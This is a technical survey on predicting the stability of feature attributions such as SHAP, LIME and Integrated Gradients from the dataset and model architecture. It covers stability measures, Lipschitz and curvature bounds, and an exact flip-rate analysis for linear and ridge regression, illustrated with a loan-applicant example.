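# Predicting the stability of feature attributions from the dataset and the model architecture

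## What has to be predicted, and from what information

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a score for its contribution, for example how far an applicant's income moved a credit model towards refusal. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), organisations in lending, healthcare and public services use such explanations to justify decisions to the people concerned, guide human reviewers and show compliance with regulations. But the scores can change when the input changes slightly, when engineers retrain the model, or when somebody simply reruns the attribution method. Attribution stability is the general term for how little they change. Practitioners would want to know it before they put a model into use, and predicting it would take the least computation if the prediction used only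 the dataset and the model architecture, which are available before training.

*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who is told that a low salary was the main reason for the rejection, and who therefore tries to earn more. The lender then retrains the model. The main reason is now the applicant's credit score, and a higher salary helps less than the applicant had reason to expect. This can happen even if the decision stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the model outputs a probability of approval that averages 0.70 over all applicants, and this applicant gets 0.12 both before and after retraining.

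| Feature | Score, first model | Score, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Credit score | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| Existing debt | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Years at address | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Loan duration | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Sum | −0.58 | −0.58 |

### How attribution methods produce scores

A model f takes an input x with d features and returns a number f(x). An attribution method returns a vector φ(f, x) with one score per feature. This notation is from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

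The input gradient is the simplest such vector. It consists of the partial derivatives of f at x, each of which measures how fast the output would change if one feature moved a little. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes it as the natural analogue of a linear model's coefficients, then shows that it fails on the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output of this network rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature gets no credit for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

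Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average for each feature by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). An attribution is complete if its scores always sum to the prediction minus a fixed reference value. The scores in the table are complete, with 0.70 as the reference value.

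*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is also complete. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's score is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, the score is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. For most other models, the exact calculation takes too much computation because it needs 2^(d−1) subsets for each feature, so software uses a random sample of subsets and fills in the unrevealed features from a sample of "background" rows.

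*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which perturbs the input x, runs the model on the perturbed copies, and fits a simpler model to the outputs. The simpler model is usually linear, with the copies nearest to x weighted most, and its coefficients are the attribution scores. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights do not guarantee completeness.

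### Three kinds of stability

Input stability means that attributions change little when the input changes slightly and the model stays fixed. Retraining stability means that they change little when engineers train the model again with another random seed, another sample or a slightly shifted dataset, and it is what the lender's model lacked. Sampling stability means that they change little when a randomized method runs again on the same model and the same input. Hwang and colleagues illustrate its absence with another rejected applicant, "Alice", from the German Credit dataset. One run of SHAP puts her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration on top. A second run, on the same trained model, puts savings, checking account and credit history there, with no overlap at all. (Usage varies in the literature. Meyer and colleagues say "robustness" when the model is fixed and "stability"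 when it changes.)

A model can have one kind of stability and lack another. A linear model's input gradient is the same vector of coefficients everywhere, so its input stability is perfect. Its sampling stability is also perfect, because computing the gradient requires no sampling. But its retraining stability may be poor, because a second training run may shift weight between strongly correlated features, such as income and credit score. Conversely, if every training run ends in the same very jagged function, gradients have perfect retraining stability but poor input stability. This is true even if the weights differ between runs, because gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, as Sundararajan and colleagues note.

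The distinction matters because each kind of instability needs a different fix. Hwang and colleagues varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately. The model's seed generally caused more disagreement between SHAP runs on German Credit (988 rows) and Diabetes (392 rows), while the explainer's seed caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. If a lender's disagreement comes mainly from the model's seed, using more background rows in SHAP would do little to reduce it.

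Early work dealt almost entirely with input stability on images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 images that a trained network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 units, which left the predicted labels unchanged. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution scores stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from gradients, Integrated Gradients or a related method, DeepLIFT. Perturbations designed to change the attributions changed them far more than random ones did, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to change.

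A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter its gradient attribution. The change they found produced a remarkably different attribution map but barely affected the class probability (0.7308 against 0.7307). They also compared model classes on a two-dimensional toy problem. LIME and SHAP scores were steady for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a two-layer neural network. This comparison is an early hint that architecture could help predict stability, although it used only one synthetic dataset.

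### Measures, and how they disagree

The two columns of the table are close by most measures. The Euclidean distance between them is √(0.06² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.085, about a fifth of the length of the first vector. Top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-ranked features that both lists contain, is 1 for k = 2 or 3 but 0 for k = 1. Spearman rank correlation, which compares the two orders on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.9. The applicant was told one reason, and that reason is now different, but only the overlap at k = 1 shows a total change.

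Measures of stability can also disagree on real data. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP with random background samples on a fixed neural network, using Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers. Almost no pair of runs was further apart in Euclidean distance than the study's reference for randomly assigned scores, yet the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. A prediction of "high stability" therefore means little without a specified measure.

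For input stability the change in the attribution needs to be set against the change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all x′ within a small distance of x. Suppose that the second column of the table came from the first model, after the applicant's income fell from $50,000 to $49,000. With income in units of $10,000 the input moved by 0.1 and the ratio is 0.85. With income in thousands it is 0.085, so comparisons make sense only on a common scale. The true maximum is also out of reach for most methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for it with at most 200 evaluations per point, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, and a limited search can only underestimate a maximum.

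For randomized methods, sampling noise does not shrink as x′ approaches x, so it can inflate the ratio without limit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found perturbation-based methods such as LIME less stable than gradient-based ones, and sampling noise may explain some of that difference.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, raised another objection, that the ratio assumes a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. In their toy example, a network gives a point and its slightly perturbed copies the same label, but its internal representation of some copies resembles that of the opposite class. They proposed three versions of relative stability. Each divides the percentage change in the attribution, computed feature by feature, by a measure of change in the model or its input, and takes the worst case over nearby inputs with the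 same predicted label. Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input, relative representation stability by the percentage change in a hidden layer, and relative output stability by the change in the model's raw output score. Despite the name, high values mean instability.

In the loan example, the attribution score for income changes by 20% and the one for credit score by 24%, so the vector of relative changes has a length of about 0.31. Dividing this by the 2% fall in income gives 15.6, regardless of the unit of income. However, the measure is too sensitive to changes in small scores. If the attribution score for loan duration had also made the trivial move from 0.02 to 0.04, that 100% change would have more than tripled the result.

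Agarwal and colleagues tested the three versions on 100 test points from each of three datasets, with 50 perturbations per point. They also proved that relative input stability is at most a multiple of relative representation stability, and that this multiple depends on how sharply the hidden layer responds to the input. For a network trained on the Adult income data, this upper bound always held and was on average 233% above the measured values. They call the bound tight, but that is a wide margin for ranking two similar designs.

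### Lipschitz constant and curvature

Attempts to predict these measures repeatedly use two properties of the model, its Lipschitz constant and its curvature. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defines a function h as L-Lipschitz if ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. Curvature is how fast the model's gradient changes with the input. It is measured by the norm of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which is zero for a linear model. Ghorbani and colleagues used curvature to explain their results, since a small perturbation δ to the input changes the gradient by approximately Hδ.

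A function's Lipschitz constant can be very different from its maximum curvature. For example, f(x) = sin(100x)/100 has slope cos(100x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. Its output stays between −0.01 and 0.01, while its gradient goes from +1 at x = 0 to −1 at x ≈ 0.031. The function f(x) = 3x has a larger Lipschitz constant of 3, but its gradient never changes because it has no curvature.

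The comparison reverses for complete attributions. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) minus the reference value, so the score changes by 3 for each unit of x on 3x and by at most 0.02 on the sine function. In one dimension, at least, the stability of gradients therefore depends on the function's curvature, while the stability of complete attributions depends on its Lipschitz constant. With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, and how that sum is divided among the features can still change.

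ReLU networks need separate treatment because they are piecewise linear. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero curvature everywhere except at x = 1, where its slope drops from 1 to 0. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the local Lipschitz ratio of the gradient is 1/0.02 = 50, and it grows without limit as the two points approach x = 1 from opposite sides. For this reason, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution within a fixed radius, which is 1 in this example however close the points are.

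### The prediction problem

What a practitioner wants to know is the value of a function:

expected stability = S(dataset, architecture, training settings, explanation method, kind of change)

The expectation is the average of a stated measure over inputs and sources of randomness, such as the training seed. Hwang and colleagues call a similar list an explanation query. It consists of a dataset, task, model class, explainer and one particular input. They stress that such a query always yields a distribution of attributions rather than a single one.

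The list must include the explanation method, because the same small change in input to the same model can change one method's attributions completely and leave another's unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to the smaller feature, so the score moves from x₁ to x₂ when the input changes from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1). Shapley values with the same baseline give each feature half the score at both points.

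How much of the function a practitioner can evaluate depends on the stage. Before training, the practitioner knows the number of rows and features, the correlations among the features, perhaps the noise in the labels, and the planned depth, activation function and regularization. The main difficulty is that there are no trained weights yet, and the same architecture can learn a nearly straight line or something like sin(100x)/100. A prediction made before training therefore has to rely on facts that restrict or influence which function the model learns.

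After one training run, engineers can use the weights to estimate the Lipschitz constant and the curvature, and they can test input and sampling stability directly on held-out data. They cannot measure retraining stability until they have trained the model several times, which takes correspondingly more compute. Computing the attributions alone can take a long time. For one configuration on Give Me Some Credit, with 9,000 test cases, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor for a single SHAP run, and they made five runs.

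Predictions also differ in strength. A guarantee sets a limit that the true value cannot cross, for example that the flip rate for income and credit score is at most 10%. The flip rate is the probability that two independently trained models rank the pair in opposite orders. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee on input stability after training. It uses the smoothness of the trained model to derive a minimum probability that nearby inputs receive nearby SHAP scores. A guarantee that the flip rate is at most 100% is true but vacuous, meaning that it is too loose to rule out any possible outcome.

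To choose between two designs, it is often enough to predict their order, meaning which one will be more stable. Meyer and colleagues state that their bounds are meant for this purpose and not for numerical accuracy. However, upper bounds alone cannot establish the order. If the instability of design A is at most 5 and that of design B is at most 8, the true values may still be 4 and 1, so the order has to be confirmed by experiments.

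The most demanding kind of prediction is a numerical forecast, such as a flip rate of 18% give or take 3 points. Only a comparison with measurements on new datasets or models shows whether it is accurate. A proposed link between architecture, data and stability is best judged by which of these kinds of prediction it provides, and at what stage.

### Why stability alone is not the goal

It is easy to make an attribution perfectly stable by giving every applicant the same scores. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) raises this objection to using sensitivity as the only measure, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* points out that a constant attribution minimizes max-sensitivity.

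A milder version occurs in practice when some SHAP users replace the random background rows with a few cluster centres, which makes reruns agree much better. Hwang and colleagues compared the results on Give Me Some Credit with SHAP scores from the full background data. The top three features differed by more than the study's randomized baseline in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. For a decision tree the figure was 89%, against 6% with random rows. They do not call this an error, because a compressed background defines a different quantity. But a lender who checked only whether reruns agreed would have chosen the cluster centres.

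Attributions should change when the features a model relies on change. If the retrained credit model really does rely more on the credit score, then giving the applicant "income" as the explanation again would be stable but false. Agarwal and colleagues argue the same for inputs on which a model behaves differently, and Ghorbani and colleagues say that in their own attacks the gradient method was working correctly and the network was fragile. In such cases, the remedy is to change the model.

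The alternative is to smooth the explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes the model's sensitivity from the explanation's and reports that averaging explanations over the surrounding region can make them both more stable and more faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* warns that lower sensitivity may reduce fidelity. These claims can both be right, because the effect of averaging depends on the function and the size of the region. Averaging the gradient of sin(100x)/100 over an interval of length 0.2 gives nearly 0 everywhere, which is a fair description of a function whose output hardly changes. But if the function is strongly curved and the region is wide enough, averaging also removes real differences between applicants.

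How stable an attribution should be depends on its use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. An engineer debugging it needs to see the noisy pixels in the attribution, even though those pixels are unstable. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model consistently relies on. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that, for this purpose, the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself.

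## Linear regression: a case that can be solved exactly

For least-squares linear regression, a long-established formula gives how much the coefficients vary from one training set to the next. SHAP scores for a linear model are multiples of the coefficients, so the same formula gives exactly how stable the scores are when the model is retrained.

Suppose a lender predicts a numerical repayment score y, and the true relationship is y = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Least squares chooses the weights ŵ that minimize the sum of squared errors on n training rows. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats these learned weights as the natural global attribution. For a single applicant, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives feature j the SHAP value ŵⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). This formula also holds for correlated features if SHAP fills in the unrevealed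 features independently of the revealed ones.

Input stability is easy to analyze here because the gradient is constant. If an applicant's features change by δ, the SHAP score of feature j changes by ŵⱼδⱼ, so the Lipschitz constant of the scores is the largest absolute weight. This constant does not measure how much the weights differ between training sets.

### The variance of a single score

When the lender draws a new training set and refits the model, ŵⱼ is the only part of the score that changes, assuming the mean E[xⱼ] is known. The variance of the score is therefore (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])² Var(ŵⱼ).

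To find Var(ŵⱼ), first regress feature j on all the other features and keep the residuals rᵢ, which are the part of feature j that the others cannot predict. These residuals are uncorrelated with the other features, so those features drop out of the least-squares solution for weight j:

ŵⱼ = Σ rᵢyᵢ / Σ rᵢ² = wⱼ + Σ rᵢεᵢ / Σ rᵢ²

The noise terms are independent, so the last term has variance σ² / Σ rᵢ². Let sⱼ² be the variance of feature j in the training data and Rⱼ² the share of it that the other features predict. Then Σ rᵢ² = n sⱼ²(1 − Rⱼ²), and

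Var(ŵⱼ) = σ² / (n sⱼ² (1 − Rⱼ²)).

*A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors* (O'Brien, 2007) derives the same formula with matrix algebra. The formula assumes that the noise is redrawn while the feature values stay the same. If the lender also redraws the feature values, and they are Gaussian, n − d − 2 replaces n, which matters only when the number of features is close to the number of rows.

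Doubling the noise variance doubles the variance of the weight, while quadrupling the number of rows halves its standard deviation. Low feature variance also makes a weight uncertain, since a lender whose applicants all earn about the same can learn little about the effect of income. But low variance hardly affects the scores of typical applicants, because for someone one standard deviation from the mean, (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])² equals sⱼ² and the two cancel. Low feature variance becomes a problem when the lender applies the model to people much further from the mean than those in the training data.

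The remaining factor, 1/(1 − Rⱼ²), is the variance inflation factor (VIF), by which collinearity multiplies the variance of a weight. In a blood-pressure example from Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors*, five other features account for 88.12% of the variance in body weight, so the VIF for body weight is 1/(1 − 0.8812) = 8.42.

A table of pairwise correlations can miss this kind of collinearity. Suppose a dataset contains ten unrelated loan balances with equal variances, and their total. The total has a correlation of only 0.32 with each balance, but the ten balances together predict it perfectly (R² = 1), so least squares has no unique solution.

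### How often two fits disagree about the order

Now take two features, income and credit score, both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. Each weight has variance σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)), and their covariance is −ρσ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). The covariance is negative because a fit that happens to give income too much weight compensates by giving the credit score too little. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

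Var(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂) = 2σ²(1 + ρ) / (n(1 − ρ²)) = 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ)).

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that the same expression is a Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. With Gaussian noise, least squares reaches this limit, so no unbiased estimator can have lower variance on the same data.

Let Δ be the true gap between the weights, and sd the standard deviation of ŵ₁ − ŵ₂. If the estimates are normally distributed, one fit puts the two features in the wrong order with probability

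q = Φ(−Δ/sd),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two independent fits disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2q(1 − q). This is the flip rate. (Caraker and colleagues use the term for q itself in their main formula, so their numbers need converting.)

With n = 1,000, σ = 1 and true weights of 1.05 and 0.95, the results are:

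| Correlation ρ | VIF | sd of ŵ₁ − ŵ₂ | One fit misranks the pair | Two fits disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.063 | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.141 | 24.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.447 | 41.2% | 48.4% |

The flip rate depends on the number of rows n and the correlation ρ only through the product n(1 − ρ). To bring the flip rate at ρ = 0.9 back down to 2.5%, the lender therefore needs ten times as many rows, or 10,000. At ρ = 0.99 it needs 100,000. If the true weights are exactly equal, the flip rate stays at 50% regardless of the number of rows.

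Small samples can cause the same problem at moderate correlations. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) simulates five features and 50 rows, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features, σ = 1 and true weights 0.135 apart. For plain least squares in this setup, the same calculation gives a flip rate of about 44% for each neighbouring pair.

The VIF alone is a poor guide to these flip rates. Analysts often treat a VIF above 10 as a sign of serious collinearity, but the pair with ρ = 0.9 falls below this threshold even though more than a third of refits reverse its order. With ρ = 0.99 and 100,000 rows, the VIF is 50 but the flip rate is only 2.5%. O'Brien makes the same point about single coefficients. In one of his hypothetical comparisons, the coefficient variance in an analysis with a VIF of 40 is only a sixth of that in an analysis with a VIF of 1.25. The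 first analysis has 1,585 rows instead of 100, and its features explain 95% of the outcome's variance instead of 40%. The VIF also understates the effect of correlation on rankings. It is the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) by which the variance of one weight grows, but the variance of the difference between the two weights grows by 1/(1 − ρ), which is nearly twice as large at high correlations.

The variance of the combined weight, Var(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂) = 2σ²/(n(1 + ρ)), falls as the correlation rises. At ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.032 for the sum and 0.141 for the difference. The lender can therefore say with confidence how much income and credit score matter together, but not which matters more. Swapping the two true weights would raise the expected squared error by only 0.2%, so the data barely distinguish the two versions. Both would belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost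 equally well.

Studies that average importance ranks over many fits can make linear regression look more reliable than it is for a lender that explains decisions with one fitted model, because the average does not show how often a single fit gets the order wrong. In simulations with 2,000 rows, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that linear models kept the same average importance ranks whether the features were independent or had a correlation of 0.9. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024) also reports correct average rankings for a correctly specified linear model at every correlation, while permutation importance from random forests overrated the correlated features. Theory predicts both linear-model results, since least squares is unbiased.

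### Individual applicants and the choice of SHAP version

The flip rates in the table apply to the global ranking and to applicants who are equally far above the mean on both features. For other applicants, the order and the flip rate depend on their own values. With ρ still at 0.9 and n at 1,000, two fits disagree only 1.1% of the time about the main feature for an applicant whose income is 1.3 standard deviations above the mean and whose credit score is 1.0 above. For an applicant whose income is 1.0 above and whose credit score is 1.1 above, the true scores are 1.050 and 1.045, and the flip rate is 50%.

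Another version of SHAP, conditional Shapley values, uses the correlations between features to estimate those it has not yet revealed. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) shows that the simple formula ŵⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) does not apply to correlated features in this version. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), conditional Shapley values split the credit between correlated features.

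For an applicant who is a standard deviations above the mean on both features, the difference between the two conditional scores is (1 − ρ)a(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂). At ρ = 0.9, the fluctuations and the expected gap are both ten times smaller than before, so the order flips just as often. Splitting credit also has a drawback, shown by an example from the same paper in which a feature with a coefficient of zero receives as much credit as the correlated feature that the model uses.

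### What the lender can calculate before training

The lender can get the sample size and the correlations from the feature columns alone. The noise variance is unknown at this stage, but it cannot exceed the variance of the outcome, which can serve as a cautious upper limit. The main obstacle is Δ, the true gap between the weights, because the lender trains the model to estimate it.

Even when Δ is unknown, the formula gives the smallest gap that can be ranked reliably with the dataset. For a flip rate of at most 2.5%, the gap must be at least 2.24 times the standard deviation of the difference. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum gap is 0.32 if the lender knows that σ = 1. If the lender has to use the variance of the outcome in place of σ², which is 4.8 in this example, the minimum gap is 0.69. This calculation gives useful information about the dataset before training, but it does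 not predict the flip rate.

Training one model gives an estimate of Δ, which may be poor. At ρ = 0.9 the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 0.14 around a true value of 0.10. The lender would forecast a flip rate of 8% from an estimate one standard deviation too high and 47% from an estimate one standard deviation too low, while the true rate is 36.5%. The forecast is least reliable for pairs whose order is in doubt.

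*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses Chebyshev's inequality to give a guarantee that does not require normally distributed scores. If the variances of two independent scores add up to at most ε times the squared gap, a single run ranks them correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. In the example with ρ = 0, this limits the misranking probability to 20%, while the normal formula gives 1.3%. Collinearity breaks the independence assumption, so the lender must use the variance of the difference instead of the sum of the two variances. At ρ = 0.9 with 1,000 rows, the limit is 200%, which is uninformative.

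### Ridge regularization

Since least squares already has the lowest variance of any unbiased method here, a lender that wants less variance from the same data has to accept some bias. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty γ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to the sum of squared errors. In matrix form, where X holds the training features, *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) gives its covariance and bias as

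Cov(ŵ) = σ²(γI + XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX(γI + XᵀX)⁻¹ and bias(ŵ) = −γ(γI + XᵀX)⁻¹w.

*Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains that ridge shrinks the weights most in the directions where the training data vary least. For two standardized, positively correlated features, it therefore shrinks the difference between the weights more than their sum. Ridge multiplies the least-squares difference by n(1 − ρ)/(n(1 − ρ) + γ) and the least-squares sum by n(1 + ρ)/(n(1 + ρ) + γ).

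With n = 1,000, ρ = 0.9 and γ = 100, ridge shrinks the sum of the weights by 5% and their difference by half. The standard deviation of each weight falls from 0.073 to 0.039, so attributions from two fits are much closer in Euclidean distance, but the expected weights also move from 1.05 and 0.95 to 0.975 and 0.925. The flip rate is still 36.5%, because ridge halves both the expected difference and its standard deviation. On any given training set, it leaves the sign of the difference unchanged, so it doesn't help a lender that reports only the top feature. The penalty can change the order when there are more than two features, or when two features are on different scales, which is one reason *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) recommends standardizing first.

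*Elliptical Insights* (2013) describes an interpretation of ridge that explains its extra stability. The estimates are the same as if the analyst had added fictitious observations with uncorrelated features and an outcome of zero. In the example, the penalty is equivalent to adding 100 invented applicants, for whom income and credit score are unrelated and neither has any effect. Whether the extra stability is an improvement depends on how plausible those applicants are.

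### Assumptions, and where they fail

The exact results assume that the linear model is correct and that the noise has the same variance in every row. If the true relationship is curved, the weights describe only the best straight-line approximation, which changes when the mix of applicants changes. Not knowing σ² is a smaller problem, because with 1,000 rows and Gaussian noise, the residuals can be used to estimate it to within about 4.5% (one standard deviation).

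The calculation also assumes that the two training sets share no rows. When a lender refreshes its data, many rows usually stay the same. If the two sets share half of their rows, the flip rate at ρ = 0.9 drops from 36.5% to about 25%. If they share all of them, the flip rate is zero, because least squares has a single solution that doesn't depend on the random seed. With more features than rows, the solution is no longer unique, since infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data equally well. Ridge restores a unique solution, but its penalty then partly determines which features receive the credit.

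Tree ensembles and neural networks generally have no unique solution that training is certain to find, so changing the seed alone can change their attributions. They also have no single weight per feature, so the variance formula doesn't apply to them. The misranking formula is more general because it requires only the mean and standard deviation of the difference between two scores, but engineers have to estimate both by retraining. Caraker and colleagues checked Φ(−Δ/sd) on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. For pairs with a gap between 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, it predicted a misranking rate of 22.7%, and the observed rate was 22.9%. For the 674 pairs with smaller gaps, it predicted 40.1%, but the observed rate was 18.0%.

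## How the smoothness of a model limits changes in SHAP and other removal-based attributions

SHAP computes its scores entirely from the model's outputs on the input and on copies of it with some features removed. If all these outputs change slowly as the input changes, the scores must too, even for neural networks. The same reasoning applies to other removal-based attributions, such as RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random subsets of features that include it.

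### Astuteness and probabilistic Lipschitzness

Khan and colleagues measure input stability by explainer astuteness. Draw two inputs x and x′ from the data, at most a distance r apart. Astuteness is the probability that their attributions satisfy

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

An astuteness of 1 means that every nearby pair passes. Astuteness rises towards 1 as λ grows, so a full description gives it as a curve over λ.

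A model f is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds with probability at least 1 − α for pairs of inputs at most r apart. This definition allows occasional jumps, which an ordinary Lipschitz constant does not. Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its output jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, as a decision tree's might. No finite Lipschitz constant exists for this model. But with r = 0.1 and L = 20, only 1.3% of the pairs violate the condition, because they lie on both sides of the jump and are less than 0.05 apart.

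### The proof for SHAP

Khan and colleagues remove a feature by setting it to zero. Let x_S be the input with every feature outside the set S set to zero. The SHAP score of feature i is then

φᵢ(x) = Σ c_S [f(x_{S∪i}) − f(x_S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features, and c_S is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. These weights sum to 1. With three features, for example, they are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

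Now subtract the score at x′ and group the terms by set:

φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′) = Σ c_S [f(x_{S∪i}) − f(x′_{S∪i})] − Σ c_S [f(x_S) − f(x′_S)].

Each bracket compares two inputs with the same features removed. Setting the same features to zero in both inputs cannot move them further apart, so each bracket is at most L‖x − x′‖ in size. Each sum is a weighted average of such brackets and has the same limit. By the triangle inequality, a single score therefore changes by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. The p-norm of a vector with d entries is at most d^(1/p) times its largest entry, which gives

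λ = 2d^(1/p)L.

For a credit model with 23 standardized features and L = 0.5, the Euclidean version (p = 2) is 2 × √23 × 0.5 ≈ 4.8. If an applicant's features move by a Euclidean distance of 0.1, the attribution vector moves by at most 0.48.

The limit on a single feature's attribution is more useful to a lender that reports the top feature. Suppose income's attribution is 0.05 larger than that of the credit score, as in the first column of the loan example. Each of the two attributions moves by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 per unit of input change, so the gap between them closes by at most 2 per unit, and income stays ahead for any change smaller than 0.025. If income is standardized and has a standard deviation of $20,000, a change of 0.025 in income alone is $500.

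For larger input changes, the bound soon exceeds the largest possible difference between SHAP vectors, so it no longer provides any information. When the output is a probability, each SHAP score lies between −1 and 1, so two vectors of 23 scores can be at most 9.6 apart. The bound reaches this value at an input distance of 2, while two random applicants with 23 independent, normally distributed features are typically about 6.7 apart.

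### How much the Lipschitz constant reveals

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is stable, because they sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. So if the output changes by some amount, the Euclidean change in the scores is at least that amount divided by √d. Together with the earlier upper limit, this puts the worst-case rate of change of SHAP scores between L/√d and 2√d L, or between 0.10 and 4.8 in the example.

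A linear model with 23 equal weights is at the bottom of this range. The Lipschitz constant of its SHAP scores is its largest weight, 0.5/√23 ≈ 0.10, which is 46 times smaller than the bound. So engineers comparing two 23-feature designs by their Lipschitz constants alone can be certain which has the better worst-case stability only when one constant is more than 46 times the other.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves, with a one-feature example, that the limit obtained by multiplying the model's constant by the explainer's cannot be lowered without further assumptions about the model or the method, such as limits on curvature.

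### Why RISE has the smaller constant but was less stable

Methods that remove one feature at a time, such as Occlusion and CXPlain, score feature i as f(x) minus the output without feature i. The same argument gives two differences per score, so λ = 2d^(1/p)L. RISE averages outputs instead of subtracting them, so only one difference remains and λ = d^(1/p)L. In the example, λ is 2.4 for RISE, half the value for SHAP. Khan and colleagues prove the RISE result only for α = 0.

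RISE had the lowest measured astuteness of the three methods in 25 of the 28 combinations of dataset and classifier that Khan and colleagues tested, even though a lender that chose a method by these constants would choose it.

The linear model with equal weights shows how this can happen. Suppose all 23 features rise together, which raises the output as fast as possible. SHAP divides the increase among the features, so its score vector moves by 0.10 per unit of input change. Each RISE score is an average output, so every feature's score rises by about half of the increase, and the vector moves by 1.25 per unit. This is about half of the bound for RISE, while the change in SHAP is only 2% of the bound for SHAP.

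Which of two methods is more astute can also depend on the model. Khan and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP using pretrained models from the OpenXAI benchmark. LIME was more astute on all four datasets when the model was a neural network, but SHAP was more astute on three of the four when the model was a logistic regression.

Their theorems do not cover the usual version of LIME for tabular data, which first sorts each feature into bins. If a bin ends at an income of $50,000, applicants with incomes of $49,999 and $50,001 can receive very different explanations, however smooth the model is.

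### Tests of the prediction

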